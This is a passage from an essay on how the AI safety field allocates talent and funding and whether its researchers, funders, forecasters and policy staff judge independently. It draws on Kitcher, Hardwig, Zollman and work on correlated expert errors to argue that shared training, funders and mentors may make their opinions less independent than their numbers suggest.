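Green-Lowe's other remedy was for funders to publish scoring criteria. A manager at one fund had once suggested a common unit, the "micro-doom", equal to a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would earn 100 of them, whether it worked through lobbying or laboratory research. The same manager later decided that such estimates were too difficult to do correctly and that funders mostly had to rely on judgement. Green-Lowe answered that if funders can't even guess the order of magnitude, they should stop picking between grants and fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which he took to be advocacy. But identifying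 the most effective category requires the same kind of estimate.

### The scarcest people may still be researchers

Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers more status and often more pay than people who build organisations, so would-be founders either leave or become researchers. He disclosed that he is a founder. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years and thought this would take many more founders and training programmes.

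A critic replied that the best safety organisations came from people who had written a lot and worked out their own view of the problem while running them. In an ordinary market, a founder who misunderstands the problem finds out by losing customers, but a safety organisation can keep its funding for years while doing something useless or harmful. Its leader therefore has to be able to notice the mistake on their own. The critic expected that young people encouraged to found something in AI safety would often end up selling training tasks to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two start-ups of this kind with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety.

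The critic also claimed that by the end of the programme half of the MATS fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd said this was wrong, and pointed out that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in 2022 and 4.3% in 2025, while mentors' ratings and programming scores had risen. The critic answered that acceptance rates would also fall if more people were applying for the prestige and the well-paid jobs that follow.

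This dispute is partly about which skill to measure. Kidd agreed that a growing number of MATS mentors care mainly about whether a fellow can do research, and much less about whether they know AI strategy. The share of fellows who look like Connectors, the people who start new research agendas, seems to have fallen, although Kidd thinks their number has grown along with the programme. A programme can therefore produce better researchers every year without adding many people who can decide what the others should work on.

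The field could have too many researchers and still be short of the most valuable ones. Even the two organisations that called for generalists thought the returns from new researchers had shrunk mainly outside the top 10%. If AI keeps taking over experiments, the surplus will grow first among junior researchers. But training fewer people wouldn't necessarily help. Nobody has a good way to tell in advance which applicants will set research agendas, so a programme that halved its intake might also lose half of those people.

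### Shortages alongside mass rejection

Employers complain that they can't find people, while applicants say nobody will take them. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) starts from the fact that far more people apply than programmes can accept, and offers template letters that would at least direct rejected applicants elsewhere. Coefficient annoyed people by talking of a shortage in a hiring round for grantmakers that drew 1,500 applicants.

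Arithmetic explains some of this. Suppose 500 people apply for a job as a programme manager. One in five is competent enough, one in five is truly committed to the mission and one in five already knows the field well. If these qualities are independent, only four applicants have all three, which is within the range that the two training organisations reported. But if the employer is willing to teach the new hire about the field, 20 applicants qualify. The shortage in this example comes mostly from the employer's requirements, and three months of training might be cheaper than leaving the job empty for a year.

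Employers may also be rejecting people who would have done well. Leaders in the 2026 interview project disagreed about whether to look first for commitment or for professional skill, so the same person could do well at one organisation and fail at the first stage of another. Chatbots have made it easy to write a decent application, so employers learn less from applications and rely more on people they already know. One small research organisation said it had no serious trouble with operations hiring; it had just filled a post through a referral. Someone who runs a careers course for experienced professionals was surprised to hear that the field lacked them, since the course had plenty, and asked for introductions.

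A shortage of supervisors often limits the number of places in research fellowships. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the program matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. At that ratio, another thousand excellent applicants would hardly change the number of places. A shortage of senior researchers can therefore, by itself, lead fellowships to reject large numbers of junior ones.

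To show a true shortage of generalists, employers would need to publish how long each kind of job stays open, how its pay compares with similar work elsewhere, and what happened when they raised the pay. If a charity offers an experienced operations director half the market salary and gets no good applicants, that is better evidence that the salary is too low than that directors are scarce. If it matches the market salary, offers to teach the subject and still can't fill the job after six months, the evidence of a shortage is much stronger. Employers could also give the same anonymous work test to insiders, outsiders and a random sample of the people they would normally reject on their CVs. If many of those people did well, the problem would be how employers select candidates. Vacancy data would still miss jobs that a researcher has taken on out of duty because nobody else was available,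 so employers should record those as well.

The training programmes have started to respond. MATS (2026) added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn fellowship, which was due to end on 4 December. The generalist residency aimed to place most of its job-seeking participants in full-time roles within a year of finishing in August. Placement rates alone won't show much about whether the field trains too many people, because a graduate may take a job that another good candidate would have had. The programmes should also ask each employer whom it would have hired otherwise, and record how often the job would have gone unfilled.

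Green-Lowe's claim needs a different test. In a few years, someone could check which of his eleven policies reached a legislature and how they got there. If most of those that did had a paid advocate, and policies without one generally stalled, his case would be much stronger. If legislators' own staff mostly found the policies in research papers after a frightening incident, the researchers he wanted to retrain would deserve some of the credit.

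## Whether separate roles give independent judgement or deference

No job in AI safety teaches people everything they need to judge strategy, so the field has to combine the judgements of people in different jobs. This works well when those people make different mistakes. If they got their beliefs from one another, they may all make the same mistake and treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

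### Why some people should pursue the worse approach

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by studying X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. Everyone agreed that X-rays gave an individual the better chance, so every chemist used them. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community never found the structure because it hadn't hedged by having some of them build models, the only method that would have worked.

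The case for hedging depends on diminishing returns. Suppose six people can work on two approaches. With *n* people, approach A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>) and approach B with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>), and the two succeed or fail independently.

| People on A | People on B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
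| 6 | 0 | 59.1% | 0% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 58.1% | 20.0% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 56.3% | 30.0% | 69.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 52.5% | 35.0% | 69.1% |

The fifth and sixth people add less than three percentage points to A's chances. If they work on B instead, its chances rise from zero to 30%.

Kitcher thought ambition could produce a good split without anyone planning it. Suppose whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and everyone on a successful team is equally likely to find it. With all six on A, each has about a 10% chance of winning, while someone who switches to B alone has a 20% chance. If we ignore cases in which both approaches work, people keep switching until four are on A and two are on B, when nobody gains by moving.

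This fails if an approach achieves almost nothing until enough people work on it, because then nobody wants to go first. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who could move a whole group at once. In AI safety, a grantmaker can do this by recruiting a founder and paying for a team. A dominant funder could increase variety if it deliberately backs some approaches it considers second best. But if it judges each proposal on its own merits and funds only the highest ranked, it will repeat the chemists' mistake. The funders whom MATS interviewed in 2024 mostly wanted more proposals in a few promising directions.

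But Kitcher's argument is about dividing people between rival methods, whereas the four jobs in AI safety often divide the work on a single method. Researchers design tests for embedded evaluators, policy specialists propose ways for government to support them, and grantmakers help pay. If embedded evaluation doesn't work, all of that effort fails. The gain also disappears if two approaches depend on the same assumption. In the example above, if B could succeed only when A did, the four-two split would have a 56% chance of success, which is worse than putting all six people on A.

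### When it is rational to defer

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) defended deference. His main example was a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how the team had arrived at a given number in it. No one person could have done the experiment, and even the physicists had to trust colleagues whose work they couldn't check. Hardwig concluded that someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

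That seems right for much of AI safety. A legislative drafter can't rerun Apollo Research's tests for deception, but would be foolish to ignore them for that reason. But Hardwig also pointed out that the case for a claim gets no stronger when another person accepts it on trust. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will automate research by 2028, a researcher believes the forecaster, a grantmaker believes the researcher, and a policy specialist believes the grantmaker. Four people hold the view, but only the forecaster has evidence for it. *Dangers of deference* argues that groups that defer like this count the same evidence several times and leave worthwhile options unexplored.

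Hardwig's defence also assumes that sustained inquiry makes an expert's views more accurate. This is doubtful for strategy, because, as Nanda argued, people get so little feedback that they can be wrong for years. Hardwig accepted that a layman can be deceived by a false claim to expertise, and that when the best experts disagree, the layman has to suspend judgement or choose on some basis other than reason. People who work on AI safety are often in the second position, since the experts disagree about whether the field should halt AI development or help the most careful company stay ahead.

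### Learning too much from one another

Even without deference, sharing evidence can lead a group to give up on a good idea too early. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. They put the probability that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who favour it test it, and both happen to get mildly discouraging results. When all four share the results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now think the old treatment is probably better, so none of them tests the new one again. Work on the old treatment gives no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake.

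If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at 56% and run another test. Zollman simulated larger groups facing this kind of choice. He found that groups whose members saw fewer of their colleagues' results were more likely to settle on the truth, but took longer. Among groups of six, the chance of success was between roughly 80% and 90% however the members were connected, while the average time ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand.

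A funder that closes a programme after poor early results may be in the same position as these researchers, particularly if no other funder continues the work. Communicating less won't always help, however. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a review of later research, Zollman writes that variety helps mainly with hard problems, because people solve easy ones without it. Several laboratory experiments have found that restricting information can help people search for solutions, but it also delays agreement and may lead to polarisation. AI safety strategy is probably hard enough for variety to help, but if dangerous AI is two years away, the field may not have time to reach the right answer slowly.

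The review also describes information cascades, in which people hear each other's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. Suppose a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. You draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your evidence, and the second person's answer adds a little more support for red. So you sensibly say "red", and so does everyone after you, even if most of them drew mostly blue. Experiments have largely confirmed that groups waste information in this way.

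People could prevent this by announcing what they drew instead of what they concluded. In AI safety, that would mean giving the reasons for a prediction and saying which parts came from somebody else. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts partly because many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. A newcomer can easily learn from such a conversation that a respected researcher expects AI to be dangerous by 2028, without learning why.

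### How many opinions fifty people have

Suppose *n* people estimate the same thing, and any two people's errors have correlation *r*. If each person's error has variance *s*², the error of their average has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. If their errors were independent, the average of *m* people would have an error variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting these equal gives the number of independent people to whom the group is equivalent:

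*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Fifty judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about two independent judges (50/25.5). The calculation follows Clemen and Winkler (1985), *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people count as | 50 people count as | 1,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
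| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A group whose opinions have a correlation of *r* counts as at most 1/*r* independent people, however large it is. At a correlation of 0.5, a field that grew from fifty people to a thousand would still have the equivalent of only about two independent opinions. It would get a lot more work done, but its average opinion would be hardly any more reliable. Correlation also limits what a forecaster gains from taking the median of many answers.

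*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collected figures from other fields. The correlation between experts' judgements was 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how much advertising it would sell, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. These numbers don't belong directly in the table. Experts can also agree because they are all right, so the correlation between their errors may be lower.

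Broomell and Budescu modelled what makes experts agree and found that the most important factor was how closely the pieces of information available to them were correlated. Experts also agree more when they weight that information in the same way. So two people with different jobs may make the same mistake because they both rely on METR's time horizons, even if they have never met.

An older formula by Hogarth, which Broomell and Budescu also discuss, shows that a group can do better with individually weaker members if they are different enough. Suppose four people's judgements each correlate at 0.6 with the truth and at 0.8 with one another. Their average judgement then correlates at 0.65 with the truth. If another four people's judgements correlate at only 0.5 with the truth, but also at only 0.3 with one another, their average correlates at 0.73 with the truth. A funder choosing between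 another committed young generalist and a former lobbyist who knows less about AI should take this into account.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied real panels of experts forecasting quantities whose true values later became known, and found that agreement between experts didn't predict how well a panel did. Panels with more similar central estimates tended to have worse statistical accuracy but smaller average percentage errors. A funder therefore shouldn't assume that agreement shows a panel to be reliable or unreliable.

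### Links between the jobs

People in AI safety often come through the same training programmes. One of these, MATS, has alumni at nearly every organisation in the field. Another, the Astra fellowship, is run by Constellation, a Berkeley centre that hosts many safety organisations. More than 80% of Astra's first cohort work full time in AI safety, at employers that include OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. The research mentors Constellation lists include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A company researcher, the outsider who evaluates the company's models and the official who reads the evaluation could all have learned about AI risk from the same few people.

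Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how young researchers can find training, money and somewhere to publish without ever leaving the field. Part of the reason, according to Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, is that someone who expects AI to take off within two years may find academic publishing far too slow. But academic reviewers from outside the field might have noticed mistakes that people inside it share.

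Money and evidence also link the roles. Most of the field's philanthropic money has come from one foundation, so researchers and policy groups have to persuade many of the same grantmakers. Those grantmakers rely for much of what they know on specialists, who often depend on grants. Forecasters extend trends that researchers measure, and other people build on the forecasts, as Gould and Bostock did with the AI Futures Project's model.

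None of this proves that the correlation is high. People who share offices and funders still disagree bitterly about whether to halt AI development and whether to trust Anthropic. But people can disagree about what to do and still share a mistaken belief. Some safety experts now think the field wrongly treated governance as a dead end for years, partly because many of its early members distrusted governments. In 2017, when Flynn was trying to recruit people for AI policy, there were very few policy specialists who could have disputed this view.

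### Has anyone measured the disagreement?

No published study seems to have measured *r*, the correlation between errors, for people in AI safety, either within a job or between jobs. The surveys that come closest measure opinions. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking?* covers the views of core alignment researchers and the wider community on controversial questions, but it doesn't separate the four jobs. Another survey compared eleven event attendees who focused on governance and strategy with eleven who focused on technical work. Its questions included what talent the field lacked, which has no correct answer to score people against.

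One commenter on a larger survey from 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, pointed out that the group was heavily selected for shared beliefs. Another complained that widely read memos by high-status people had promoted the risk of humans using AI to seize power, and that the organisers had put those memos on the reading list. Someone replied, conceding that some people had read the memos before answering the survey but denying that they had been as strongly influenced as the comment implied. If attendees ranked this risk highly, they may have judged the arguments well or picked up the view that week. Surveying them before they received the reading list would have helped to show which.

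The best evidence comes from the 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters and experts had different training and different views about the danger from AI, but they made some of the same mistakes, such as underestimating AI progress and expecting cheap hydrogen. These examples aren't enough to calculate a correlation between the two groups' errors.

Measuring *r* would be fairly easy. Ten people from each job could privately answer the same fifty questions about the coming year before discussing them. Once the outcomes were known, somebody could calculate how closely their errors correlated. If the correlation were 0.6 between people in the same job and 0.2 between people in different jobs, forty people from a single job would count as 1.6 independent people, while ten from each of the four jobs would count as 3.2. If the correlation between jobs were also 0.6, the mixed group would count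 as 1.6 too, and consulting people from all four jobs would make the average no more accurate than consulting people from one. The result would be much better than a guess based on job titles, though it might not apply to questions of long-term strategy.

### Training, fellowships and strategy groups

Broader training might reduce deference by giving specialists enough knowledge to question each other. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines?* argues that surveys and forecasts are only as good as their participants' independent thinking, and that people should try to understand the arguments themselves. Hardwig would reply that nobody has time to do this for every subject. A sensible compromise is to study a few questions that matter for your own decisions, defer on the rest and tell people when you are deferring.

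Someone at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, spent more than 100 hours thinking about strategy and published notes on eleven ways to make a plan. One method starts with a list of risks, breaks each into scenarios and steps, and looks for something that could block each step. About five risks produced some 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of measures, many of which conflicted. The resulting plans tended to be to muddle through by doing generally good things. Working backwards from milestones gave more direction. They also warn that most people gravitate towards plans that suit their background or ideology, and recommend making the best case for an unfamiliar plan. This seems like good advice, though nobody has tested whether people who follow it choose better plans.

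Strategy fellowships offer more time and expert criticism. Astra's new track runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and pays $8,400 a month, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*. Fellows meet a mentor every week, and a few pursue their own research. In its announcement of the track, Constellation promises more than 25 mentors, including some from Coefficient Giving and the AI Futures Project, and exercises that test plans against the incentives of policymakers and AI companies. It says it started the track because organisations had complained that even graduates of established programmes often lacked strategic thinking and initiative.

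The track could teach a researcher how a grantmaker or a legislator thinks. It could also make the field's opinions more alike, since the fellows will learn from people who already shape those opinions, and Constellation encourages applicants to include a reference from its own network. The first cohort's success in finding jobs shows that employers liked them, but not whether they judge strategy any better, and it's too early to tell for the current fellows. Constellation could make the effect easier to study by asking fellows to write down their views on disputed questions before they arrive and when they leave. If their views moved towards their mentors' without better reasons, the programme would be spreading deference.

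Dedicated strategy groups can study questions in more depth because their staff don't also have to run experiments or process grants. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set out a basic budget of $4.1 million for 2026, enough for about 13 full-time-equivalent staff. Forethought planned to study subjects including how AI systems should behave when people ask for help gaining power, how to prevent AI-enabled coups, and whether humans could make deals with AIs to reduce the risk of a takeover. It also planned to work with companies on safeguards and to hand some military policy work to organisations better placed to do it.

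Forethought adds variety because few other groups have time for such questions. Its work still has to persuade some of the field's main funders, since Coefficient Giving and Longview both evaluated it and recommend it to donors. Their recommendations may just mean that the work is good. A funder that wanted more independence could pay for two strategy groups with different starting assumptions and ask each to publish its conclusions before seeing the other's. The groups would probably duplicate some work, but any agreement between them would be stronger evidence that they were right.

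### People who change jobs

In Astra's first cohort, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with Daniel Kokotajlo on the scenario that became *AI 2027*. Fellows from that cohort later co-founded the AI Futures Project, where Lifland forecasts the effects of rules for AI companies and also argues for stronger rules. Few legislative staff could make such forecasts, but Lifland has a stake in the results.

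Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and former adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His understanding of alignment research could help a foundation with so few AI safety staff avoid expensive mistakes. But he is married to one of the people who investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Although he joined after that investigation, the same few people are likely to be involved the next time OpenAI needs an outside investigator.

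Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board before leading work on Anthropic's safety policy. He knows how a funder chooses grantees and how an AI company's board works, and it would be hard to learn both without holding those positions. His family ties to people at OpenAI and Anthropic make his conflicts of interest unusual too.

The outside reviewers that Anthropic's policy calls for could deal with some of this, but disclosure and outside review don't make opinions independent. If Coefficient's priorities and Anthropic's safety policy rest on the same view of AI risk, that may be partly because Karnofsky helped shape both, so anyone deciding how much to trust that view should count his opinion only once.
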